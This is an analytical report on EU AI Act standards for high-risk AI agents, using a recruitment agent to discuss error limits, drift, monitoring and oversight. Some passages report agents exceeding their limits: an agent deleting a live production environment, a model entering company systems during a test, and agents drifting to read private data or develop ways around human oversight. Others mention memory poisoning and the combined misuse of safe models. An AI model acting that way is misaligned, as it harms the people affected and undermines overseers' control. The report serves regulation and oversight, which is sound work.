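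## Do the European standards set limits or only procedures?

The two most advanced European texts, EN 18286 on quality management and the draft prEN 18228 on risk management, require the provider to set limits and test against them, but neither sets an acceptable level of error or harm. A laboratory can only pass or fail an agent against a set limit, so under these texts it would have to use the provider's.

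### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

JTC 21 circulated the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), in October 2025 and revised it before publication, so the cited edition may differ in detail. Under the draft, a provider has to set up and document at least the following:

- Compliance strategy: for each essential requirement, the provider chooses a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. It must justify either of the last two with evidence.
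- Responsibilities: top management adopts a quality policy and assigns roles, including one for approving measures against risks.
- Design: the provider translates its legal duties into explicit features of the system, which must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable.
- Testing: the provider checks the system against written test plans that others could reproduce.
- Suppliers: it selects and monitors the companies that supply models, data or services.
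- Changes: it has procedures for detecting and reviewing changes in the system, including unintended ones.
- After sale: it monitors the system until nobody uses it any more. It reports serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies or critical infrastructure fails.

The reporting deadlines, which come from the Act, are the only numerical limits in the draft.

The clause on testing comes closest to an outcome requirement. Test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The software company would have to turn the Act's "appropriate level" of accuracy into, for example, "The agent rejects at most 4% of applicants who meet every requirement in the job advertisement." An auditor could object if the company had no limit, a vague one, or a test that nobody could repeat. The auditor would find it harder to object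 to the 4% itself, because the draft requires only that the test plans suit the system's purpose.

In an example about a company developing a recruitment system, the draft calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential." But the example illustrates a clause under which providers "should consider" consultation, so it imposes no duty. An annex, also non-binding, lists the criteria for acceptable risk among the subjects to discuss with the people affected. If the company chooses to consult job applicants, they might therefore have a say in how many wrongful rejections are tolerable.

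Annex ZA, which matches the clauses to the Act, shows how far the presumption of conformity would reach. It covers Article 17(1) point by point, the first sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. It leaves out Article 17(2), on adapting the quality system to the provider's size, and matches no clause to Articles 9, 10 or 12 to 15. Article 17 requires the quality system to include risk management, but under the annex this point is covered only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9. For that, the provider needs prEN 18228 or a method of its own.

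### Risk management, step by step

The risk management standard is still a draft. The German public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), follows established product safety principles and takes some definitions from EN ISO 14971, the medical device standard.

The provider has to identify the system's intended purpose, including any use its sales material promises. If the brochure offers an agent for "any vacancy", the provider has to consider the hiring of surgeons as well as warehouse staff. It also has to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, intentional or not, such as an employer using the recruitment agent to decide whom to make redundant. The definition of misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, such as one an applicant uses to tailor an application to the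 agent.

The draft next distinguishes a hazard from the events that turn it into harm. In the recruitment agent, the hazard might be a ranking that favours uninterrupted careers. The risk scenario could be a well-qualified nurse applying after two years of parental leave. The hazardous situation arises when the agent prepares a rejection email that no recruiter will see, and the harm is a lost chance of a job and possibly unlawful discrimination. Separating these events helps the provider see where it could intervene, by changing the ranking or stopping the email.

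For each scenario, the provider estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. If the agent handles 20,000 qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects 3% of them, it harms 600 people a year. Severity is harder to estimate. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 uses a definition of severity from an earlier version of the risk draft, which includes the number of people at risk, whether anyone can repair the harm, and whether children are among those affected. It does not require a numerical measure.

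The provider compares these estimates with its criteria for acceptable risk. The draft makes the provider's management responsible for the policy behind the criteria. It has separate processes for individual risks and for the overall risk. Its scope requires objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Testing follows a written plan and can include trials in real conditions. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds beforehand, so the provider cannot measure an error rate of 3.8% and then set the limit at 4%. A trial with real applicants may require their informed consent, because any rejections would affect them.

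If a risk is too high, the provider must under Article 9 first remove or reduce it through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards against what remains, and finally inform the deployer. The company could remove the agent's permission to send rejections, make it refer doubtful cases to a recruiter, and include a warning about interrupted careers in the manual. The warning alone would not be enough if a design change was feasible.

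The provider then judges whether the risks that remain after these controls, called residual risks, are acceptable both individually and together. For example, an agent might stay within its limits for wrongful rejections, misdirected emails and unreadable file formats, but all three might harm the same disabled applicants.

After the sale, the provider collects and reviews information about the system and acts on it. Wrongful rejections are unusually difficult to monitor, because the employer learns how the people it hired perform but nothing about those it turned away. The provider could ask recruiters to re-examine a random sample, say 20 of the 300 rejected applications for each vacancy. Without such a check, a monitoring report could show no complaints and miss almost every error.

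### How two providers could both comply

Suppose two providers, A and B, sell competing recruitment agents and both follow all these steps. A compares its agent with the best products on the market, while B compares its agent with human recruiters, who wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants in B's own study.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for wrongful rejections | 2% | 8% |
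| Test result | 1.5% | 7% |
| Provider's verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Wrongful rejections among 50,000 qualified applicants | 750 | 3,500 |

Both limits are objective in that another assessor could repeat the test and reach the same verdict. A limit of 30% would be just as objective. A provider's own criterion can therefore make the requirement clear enough to test while leaving it easy to meet.

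Even the comparison in the table assumes that both companies count qualified applicants the same way. Provider A might count applicants as qualified if they meet every requirement in the advertisement, while B might count only those whom a panel of recruiters would have interviewed. Their error rates would then measure different things, even if the numbers were identical.

Critics can argue that a standard that gives providers this freedom to define "acceptable" adds paperwork but no protection, because Article 9 already requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The standard could even weaken the law. If the Commission cites it without restrictions, provider B would gain a presumption of conformity for a limit that it chose itself, and could probably sell its product for less than A because it spent less on reducing errors.

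But meeting its own 8% limit is not legally enough for B if better design could feasibly reduce its errors further, and A's product suggests that it could. The draft also tells providers to take into account the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If only A achieves 1.5%, B can reply that A's method is not yet general practice. Once five competitors achieve it, that defence becomes much weaker. The acceptable error rate would then fall without a revision to the standard, which is an advantage over a fixed number.

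But "feasible" is not a precise limit either. The Commission's original proposal for the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Reasonableness and other principles for deciding how much risk management is enough*, argued that this was unworkable, especially if interpreted narrowly. They contrasted it with the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. The provider of a recruitment agent can always reduce wrongful rejections by making the agent reject fewer people, but an agent that rejects nobody is useless to the employer. The final Act refers to technical feasibility instead, which still does not determine how much usefulness a provider has to give up.

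### Do uses differ too much for a number?

Defenders of the draft can answer that one error limit could not suit exam marking, border control and recruitment. Bisconti and Galisai would leave such limits to sector profiles for this reason. This is an argument against a single limit for all AI systems, but not against one for recruitment agents. Even within recruitment, a hospital that cannot find enough nurses might want a much lower limit than a company with 4,000 applicants for one job.

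The Joint Research Centre took a similar position in its 2024 brief, which does not necessarily express the Commission's official view. It said standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system or specific measures against every risk, but it did not want them to contain only procedures. On risk management, it said standards should define both "the processes and outcomes to be achieved", and providers should show that their measures work through tests with suitable metrics and thresholds. It also wanted evidence that a provider's chosen accuracy thresholds are appropriate. It warned that a large number of requirements would be highly counterproductive, especially if they were abstract or open.

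Measured against this brief, prEN 18228 is right to require criteria and tests, but its requirements for evidence to support the criteria are weak. The draft has an annex on objective evidence for acceptability criteria, but the annex is informative, so a provider can depart from it and still conform. JTC 21 could strengthen the binding text without choosing a number by requiring providers to compare their limit with competing products and with human performance, and to explain why a stricter limit is not feasible. Provider B would then have to explain in writing why its agent makes almost five times as many errors as A's.

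Authorities could also challenge such documents. They can demand the provider's risk file, and Article 82 lets them order measures even against a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This is a real safeguard, and a written 8% limit gives an authority something definite to challenge. But the authority has to notice the problem first, and few wrongly rejected applicants will know enough to complain. It would then have to say what limit it would have accepted. If a Spanish authority chose 3% and a German one 6%, the same agent could be legal in one country and not in the other, a difference that standards should prevent.

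### Does medical device law work the same way?

The sentence about acceptable risk levels in prEN 18228 repeats one in ISO 14971 almost word for word, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Medical device manufacturers have used ISO 14971 for years and few people would call it empty, so the comparison favours the AI draft, at least on paper.

However, many common devices have product-specific standards in addition to ISO 14971, and these set numerical limits. For automatic blood pressure monitors, ISO 81060-2 limits the average error to 5 millimetres of mercury and the standard deviation to 8, usually in a study of at least 85 people. IEC 60601-1, on electrical safety, allows at most 10 microamperes of current to leak into a patient in normal use through a part connected to the heart. A manufacturer that decided to accept an average error of 15 millimetres could follow every step of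 ISO 14971, but its monitor would still fail the test in ISO 81060-2. Recruitment agents have no comparable standard with numerical limits.

Most medical devices above the lowest risk class also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that audits the manufacturer, examines technical files and can refuse a certificate. The notified body can therefore object to a lenient criterion before patients use the device. Providers of recruitment agents assess themselves, so an outsider may not see provider B's 8% limit until after the agent has been sold.

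Novel medical software often has no product-specific standard, so the notified body has to judge the manufacturer's criteria using clinical evidence and experience with similar devices. Notified bodies can also miss serious problems. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality system. EN 18286 is also a quality-system standard, so an AI provider could likewise meet it and still sell an unsafe product.

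Medicine also differs because a patient who accepts the risks of a pacemaker usually receives its benefits. With a recruitment agent, the employer saves time while the applicants bear most of the risk, so even a large benefit for the employer would be a poor reason to call a wrongful rejection acceptable. ISO 14971 has a separate clause on weighing benefits against residual risks, but prEN 18228 has no corresponding heading.

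The medical comparison therefore supports leaving numerical limits out of a general risk standard, as long as other standards set them and outsiders check the result. The recruitment agent has neither standards that set such limits nor an outside check.

### What do companies want?

For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Participants ranged in size from five employees to about 4,000. The interviews took place before the enquiry drafts appeared, so they show companies' expectations and fears about the standards, not how the texts worked in practice.

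Many did not know what evidence would satisfy an assessor, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturing company could document how it developed its system but was unsure which methods it could use to validate the system's performance. A procedural standard would probably help this company least, because it could already describe its process.

Financial technology start-ups had the opposite worry, that overly prescriptive requirements would favour established institutions, as they believed had happened with EU payment rules. Providers also expected compliance to require about €100,000 a year for staff and 10–20% of their managers' time, a heavy burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees.

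Kilian and colleagues recommend threshold-based standards, which specify a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. This is their own proposal, not a finding from the interviews, but it could address both complaints. If a standard specified the error limit and the test, the manufacturing company would know what to prove, and a start-up could use an unusual method without defending each step. ISO and IEC similarly prefer to describe performance instead of design.

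Kilian runs an AI testing company, CertifAI, which could gain business from standards with measurable thresholds. This is a reason to ask who would pay for the tests, though it does not make the proposal wrong. A test with 5,000 applications costs a small provider about as much as a large one, so thresholds could favour established companies. The paper proposes no specific numbers for recruitment or any other use. It acknowledges that drafting such standards would take deep technical expertise, and calls for more technical experts on the committees. JTC 21 would still have to decide whose interests determine the limit.

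### Can a fundamental right have a limit?

Engineers have long experience setting limits on physical harm but much less setting limits on harm to rights. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an online forum for standards experts, Prinzie asked for methods of defining acceptable residual risks to fundamental rights and said they were lacking. Prinzie's example was a system that wrongly rejects a student, which might infringe the right to education, an infringement that the system's benefits typically cannot compensate for. The only respondent recommended involving affected people and combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives, but also suggested a draft on using AI to manage computer networks, which illustrates how few methods were available.

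Limits are hard to set partly because lawyers usually ask whether somebody's rights were violated, while risk managers ask how likely and how severe a harm is. A court would not excuse discrimination against one applicant just because the agent had treated 99 others fairly. A standard that declared a 1% rate of discrimination acceptable would seem to permit something the law forbids.

Still, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate restrictions on many rights, while a few, such as the ban on torture, are absolute. The table of contents in DIN's edition of prEN 18228 lists an annex, also informative, on the scope, strength and character of a right and on how to assess the extent of an interference. The draft therefore treats at least some interferences as a matter of degree.

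For some rules, the appropriate limit is zero. The recruitment agent should never reject a woman because she is a woman. An assessor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and look for systematic differences in the results. But a finite test can show only that the rate of discrimination is probably below a certain level, not that it is zero. The standard could therefore specify the smallest rate the test must be able to detect, while the legal prohibition remained absolute.

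Differences between groups are harder to judge because they can have several causes. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for recruitment. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, authorities generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. If an agent invites 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The ratio alone can neither prove nor rule out unlawful discrimination. EU law has no such fixed threshold, and courts examine the circumstances of each case.

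The American rule shows that an authority can use a number to determine when somebody has to investigate, without declaring a certain amount of discrimination acceptable. A European standard could use limits in the same way. If an agent exceeded a limit, its provider would have to find the cause and either correct it or justify the difference. Applicants could sue even if the agent stayed within the limit. The risk is that providers would adjust their products to score 0.81 and stop looking for problems.

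An average can also hide a high error rate among the people who most need protection. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects 20 of 1,000 qualified applicants, so it meets provider A's 2% limit. If 50 of the applicants are blind and ten of the 20 errors affect them, the error rate is 20% for blind applicants and about 1% for everyone else. To protect rights, a standard would have to require separate results for the groups at risk, and the provider would need enough test applications from each group to detect such a difference.

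## How do the AI Act and its standards apply to an AI agent?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but it covers them as AI systems. It defines an AI system as a system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The recruitment agent fits this definition when it reads applications and sends emails. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the European Commission's help desk for companies, calls the Act's definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". Nannini and colleagues agree. They think legislators left out a separate category deliberately, because a definition of a particular design would need revision whenever engineers changed that design.

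The duties on risk, oversight and accuracy apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent's use determines whether it is one.

### The same software in two jobs

Suppose the software company also sells a meeting agent with the same model and the same kinds of tools as its recruitment agent. It reads transcripts of staff meetings, writes summaries and emails each participant a list of tasks. The recruitment agent is high-risk and needs a conformity assessment, but the meeting agent is normally subject only to the transparency duties of Article 50, such as telling people they are dealing with AI.

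An agent that summarizes meetings is also evaluating applicants if the meeting is a job interview and the summary rates the candidate. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret evaluation to include any assessment of suitability that appreciably influences the decision. A tool that only presents facts about applicants may not count as evaluating them.

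The agent is still high-risk if a recruiter approves every decision, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people. The European Commission gives the example of an exempt program that writes job descriptions from qualifications a recruiter has supplied. A program that chooses the qualifications itself and then scores CVs against them is high-risk.

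The company could not avoid the high-risk requirements by splitting its agent into one program that reads applications, another that scores them and a third that sends the emails. Under the draft guidelines, linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, and the text explicitly includes agentic systems. A separable step, such as converting file formats, can stay exempt. Treating linked components as one system suits agents because an assessor who examined each program alone would miss errors that arise when one passes its output to the next.

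The guidelines are not binding. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### An agent for any task

Many agents are sold without a specific purpose. Suppose a provider advertises an "assistant for all your office work" that can use a browser, spreadsheets and email, and a personnel manager asks it to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its manuals, contracts and advertising. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the assistant sorting CVs.

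Nannini and colleagues see two options for such a provider. It can exclude high-risk uses both by contract and by technical means, or it can design for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. The second option would be very demanding, because the provider would have to show suitable accuracy for exam marking, credit scoring and recruitment at once. Tolerable error differs so much between these uses that JTC 21 has not set a limit for any of them.

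Most providers will probably prefer to exclude the high-risk uses, but blocking them technically is also difficult. The assistant would have to recognise job applicants even when the manager calls them "profiles" and asks which ones "look most promising". A standard could at least make the exclusion testable by having a laboratory submit several hundred disguised requests and count how many the assistant carries out.

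If the employer uses the assistant for recruitment even though the provider has clearly excluded that use, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then has to produce a technical file and a risk assessment for software it did not build. The original provider normally has to help a new provider with documentation, but not if it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then have these duties even though it knows less than the original provider about how the agent works.

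### The model and the system built on it

Most agents run on a general-purpose model from a separate developer. The Act regulates the model under Chapter V and the agent, if it is high-risk, under Chapter III. The Commission's AI Office supervises model developers, while national authorities supervise most providers of high-risk systems.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also supply technical documentation. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can also help determine whether it poses systemic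 risk.

The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code already deals with agents to some extent. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, notes that it covers tool use, interaction with other AI systems, and a model's tendency to collude. Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

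JTC 21's standards therefore cover the recruitment agent but not the model inside it. The division makes sense because a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still rank nurses unfairly. It also means that no single company tests everything:

| Company | Main duty under the Act | What it is best placed to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Evaluates the model if it has systemic risk, and documents its abilities and limits | How the model follows instructions and uses tools in general |
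| Supplier of a built-in tool | Agrees in writing to give the provider the necessary information and technical access | Whether the tool works as described |
| Provider of the agent | Meets Articles 9 to 15 and assesses the complete system | The model, tools and memory together, on job applications |
| Employer | Follows the instructions and monitors the agent in use | Results for its own vacancies and recruiters |

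The duty on tool suppliers does not cover tools released under a free and open-source licence, which may include many of the connectors that agents use. The provider has to find out for itself how those tools behave.

A provider that trains the model further can become a model developer too. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's non-binding guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A recruitment company that trains a model further on a few thousand past applications would use a tiny fraction of this, so the original developer remains responsible for the model. But that developer may never see how the further training changed the model's assessment of applicants.

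### One assessment, until a "substantial modification"

The provider of a high-risk system assesses it before sale, and again only after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. Changes that the provider determined and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning.

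Four changes to the recruitment agent show where this definition works:

- The provider replaces the model with a newer one. If it had not planned for this and the new model makes more errors, the change is probably substantial.
- The provider adds a tool that searches applicants' social media. This creates new risks to privacy and equality, so it is probably substantial too.
- An employer starts using the agent to choose whom to make redundant. The purpose has changed, and the employer may become the provider.
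- The agent remembers which candidates recruiters liked, and over six months its rate of wrongful rejections rises from 3% to 5%. Nobody made a decision to change it, and no single day marks the modification.

The last case is behavioural drift, which EU product law does little to address. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general guide to product rules, a software update creates a new product only if three conditions are met. The update must change the functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard must have changed or the risk grown, and somebody must then supply the modified product. The drifting agent performs differently and is riskier, but nobody has supplied it again, so it is not a new product under this test. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch between separate updates and continuous change the deepest structural tension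 in the current framework.

### Three ways in which an agent changes

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, of which the easiest to handle is adaptation that the provider expected. For example, an agent might choose from a documented list of tools, use what it read earlier in the session, or look up documents before answering. These are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them.

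This gives providers a reason to describe the expected behaviour as broadly as possible. For example, "The agent adapts to recruiters' preferences" would cover nearly everything its memory could do. A standard could prevent this by requiring boundaries that an assessor can check, such as "The memory stores criteria for the current vacancy but no information about earlier candidates, and it is erased when the vacancy closes."

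The second mechanism is learning after sale, for example when the provider retrains the model on recruiters' decisions. A resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered it. Retraining is relatively easy to control if the provider decides when each update takes effect and tests it beforehand, but the provider can't test each update first if the agent updates itself after every decision.

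Nannini and colleagues consider emergent drift the hardest case. An agent may find uses for its tools that the provider never expected, build up a memory that shifts its behaviour, combine tools to do things outside its documented purpose, or develop ways around human oversight. The recruitment agent might have access to the employer's email to find references. If it began to read recruiters' private remarks about a candidate's health, it would be using only permitted tools, but the provider would never have assessed the result.

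An attacker can also cause drift by planting false information in the agent's memory that affects the agent only under certain conditions. Drift may be hard to predict even without an attack. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath, who found that drift in multi-agent systems was measurable but did not progress steadily. Three months with little drift would therefore be weak evidence about the next three.

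From this they conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that cannot detect when its agent has left the range of behaviour it assessed also cannot show that the agent is still accurate, robust and under effective oversight. They are wrong about the timing, because the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment had not started when the paper appeared in April 2026 and do not start until December 2027. The argument is still convincing as an interpretation of what the duties will demand. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, and a provider cannot demonstrate that with a test from before the sale if the agent has changed since.

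The conclusion excludes fewer agents than it may seem to. For example, a recruitment agent has little room for untraceable drift if it uses a fixed model version and a fixed list of tools, and erases its memory after every vacancy. This would be less convenient, because recruiters would have to explain their preferences again for each vacancy.

The Act may not cover some older agents. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, it covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. It is unclear whether a growing memory counts as such a change. If it does not, a private employer could keep using an agent from before the cut-off for years, outside the Act, as its behaviour drifted.

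### Saved versions and alarms

As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose treating the agent's running state as a series of versions. The provider would save the list of tools, the memory and the rules in force at set intervals. It would keep comparing the agent's behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and reassess the agent if the difference exceeded a threshold. It would follow a written procedure to determine whether the change was a substantial modification.

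An agent's results can vary between runs even when nothing about it has changed, and saved versions help the provider tell this variation from a real change. Suppose the provider runs the January version ten times on the same 5,000 applications from qualified people, and it wrongly rejects between 2.8% and 3.3% of them each time. If the June version wrongly rejects between 4.6% and 5.1%, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The provider can then put the June memory into the January version. If the error rate rises to the June level, the memory is probably the cause.

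Monitoring in real use is harder because somebody has to find out which rejections were wrong. Suppose experts check the agent's decisions on 400 qualified applicants every month. At the original rate of 3%, they would find 12 wrongful rejections on average. If an alarm goes off whenever they find 19 or more, it will go off by chance in about 3.5% of months while the rate is still 3%, or roughly once in two and a half years. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the experts will find 20 on average, and the alarm will have about a 62% chance of going off in the first month and about an 86% chance of going off within two months.

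A lower threshold would catch the drift sooner but produce more false alarms. Checking more applicants would allow earlier detection with fewer false alarms, but at ten minutes each, checking even 400 a month would take about 67 hours. A small employer may not have 400 qualified applicants in a year, so the provider would need to combine results from many customers. Those customers' agents may have drifted in different directions, since each has its own memory, and an average could hide the worst one.

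### Could a standard set the thresholds?

A general standard could hardly treat an increase of two percentage points as too much in every case, for the same reasons that it cannot set one error limit for all uses, but it could specify how reliable the alarm must be. For example, it might require a provider to have at least an 80% chance of detecting any rise above its declared limit within two months, with no more than one false alarm a year. Two assessors could check that from the sample size and the threshold. This would make the monitoring requirement definite, but the provider would still choose the limit and could choose a lenient one.

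*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) goes further and treats conformity as a failure rate with a confidence level and an expiry date. Its main criticism of the Act is that a provider's claim of conformity has neither. Under this approach, the recruitment agent's provider might have to claim "with 95% confidence, at most 4% wrongful rejections, valid for six months". An expiry date would be especially useful for agents because the provider would have to test again even if nobody had noticed a change.

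The same paper treats a system as substantially modified whenever the digest, or fingerprint, of its configuration changes. A program can check this instantly, but the rule is much stricter than the Act, which exempts changes that the provider foresaw or that do not affect compliance. If the fingerprint included the memory, the recruitment agent could need a new assessment after every conversation with a recruiter, but leaving the memory out would miss the drift in the example. A committee could combine the two methods, using fingerprints for the model, tools and rules, and statistical alarms for the memory.

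The provider could not control every cause of drift. It cannot save a version of a model that runs on the developer's computers, and if the developer withdraws the model, nobody outside the developer can repeat the January test. A saved memory may also contain personal data about applicants, which data protection law may require the provider to delete. A standard on versions would therefore have to specify how long providers keep each version and what they may remove from it, and providers would need contracts that guarantee access to a fixed model for that long.

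### When agents meet other agents

Applicants can use agents too. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent that rewrites a CV to suit a vacancy is not high-risk, because the candidate controls it outside the employer's recruitment process. If such an agent learns which phrases the employer's agent ranks highly, equally qualified applicants who write their own CVs could move down the ranking, even if both agents work as their providers intended. The rule that treats linked agents as one system would not apply, because the two agents belong to different people and serve different purposes.

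Models that are safe separately can also cause harm when combined. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which reports the experiment, concerns people who deliberately divide a harmful task between models, though Nugteren attributes the failure solely to the interaction. The study shows that testing each model separately is not enough to guard against misuse, but it does not show how often ordinary agents accidentally cause harm together.

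The Act requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others where relevant, but each provider sees only its own side of an interaction and cannot test every combination. For example, 20 recruitment agents and 50 agents for applicants would form 1,000 pairs, and each update would create new ones. Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, suggests testing types of situation instead, such as conflicting instructions or competition with another agent. Model developers would have to state which interactions they had not tested, while providers and deployers would do most of the testing in their own settings.

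Nugteren wants technical standards to include such tests, but only after pilot projects. That caution seems right, because finding the cause of a failure is still difficult. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in only 14.2%. Providers often could not meet a standard that required them to identify the faulty agent after every incident.

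### Does the Act need rules written for agents?

The Commission seems to believe that the present law and more guidance will be enough. It published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Their examples include agents, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes, but they cover what people must be told, so they do not help an assessor measure an agent's conduct. The guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain matter more for drift. The AI Office was developing both in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank, but neither seems to have appeared by early December.

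In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents, as Soares describes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how the AI Office could use its powers over an unreleased model, because the Act is built around placing products on the market. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

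These cases fall under the rules for models, so JTC 21's standards would not have prevented them even if finished. But the cases weaken the argument that a broad definition is enough, because people can agree that the Act covers a system and still disagree about which duty applies and when.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, forecast in a 2025 report that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Two of its staff, Gardhouse and Oueslati, argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. The Act's data rules, for example, assume a finite set of data that the provider can check before sale, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to address agents explicitly, especially on human oversight, data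 that agents gather continuously, and accuracy and robustness in tasks without a single right answer.

It is too early to say whether the forecast was correct, because the drafts on oversight, accuracy and robustness are unfinished. Nannini and colleagues report that the risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, which supporters of technology-neutral standards can cite in their favour. But a provider could satisfy a duty to "consider" autonomy with a page of general remarks.

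It would be much easier to check a requirement to list every external tool, state what the memory keeps, and repeat specified tests whenever either changes. Such a requirement would also be technology-neutral, since it would apply to any system with tools or a memory. Whether a standard contains the word "agent" therefore matters less than whether its tests were designed with tools, memory and long tasks in mind.

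Other proposals would change which agents count as high-risk. The Future Society has suggested that the novel risks of agents may justify updating Annex III. Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo propose a "Risk Jump", under which a highly autonomous system would be high-risk whatever its use. The Risk Jump could cover programming agents, which usually fall outside the high-risk rules today. One such agent, Amazon's Kiro, deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati.

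Nugteren supports considering a threshold for autonomy when the Commission amends Annex III, but would also take account of whether an agent acts on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. But Article 7 lets the Commission add uses only within the areas that Annex III already lists, such as employment or education, so a threshold that applied across all areas would need new legislation. It would also need a definition of autonomy precise enough to put two similar agents in the same class.

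An annex on agents in each of JTC 21's existing standards would be more useful than moving more agents into the high-risk class, which would increase the number of products waiting for assessment without giving assessors any new tests. The annex to the quality management standard could specify which changes a provider may declare in advance, and the robustness annex could set the conditions for repeating a test. JTC 21 could argue that such annexes belong to the standards the Commission has already requested, so they might avoid the pause on new projects. The annexes would have to be binding rather than informative.

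## Can human oversight of an agent be made testable?

Article 14 of the AI Act covers both whether a person can stop an AI system and whether they would notice that it needs stopping. An assessor can test the first by measuring how quickly an agent stops when a recruiter presses a button. The second is much harder to test because it depends on the recruiter, the workload and the setting as well as the software.

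### What Article 14 demands

The oversight measures that Article 14 requires must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a stop button, or specify one for the deployer, such as a second recruiter who checks rejections. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies;
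- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for uses such as border control. It does not require anyone to confirm a recruitment agent's decisions in advance. Under Article 26, as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) summarises it, the deployer must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, and suspend the system if risks arise.

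The AI Act requires the provider only to help people remain aware of automation bias, not to prevent it. A recruiter could know all about the bias and still approve 400 rejections in ten minutes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the Act should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk directly. It calls for harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

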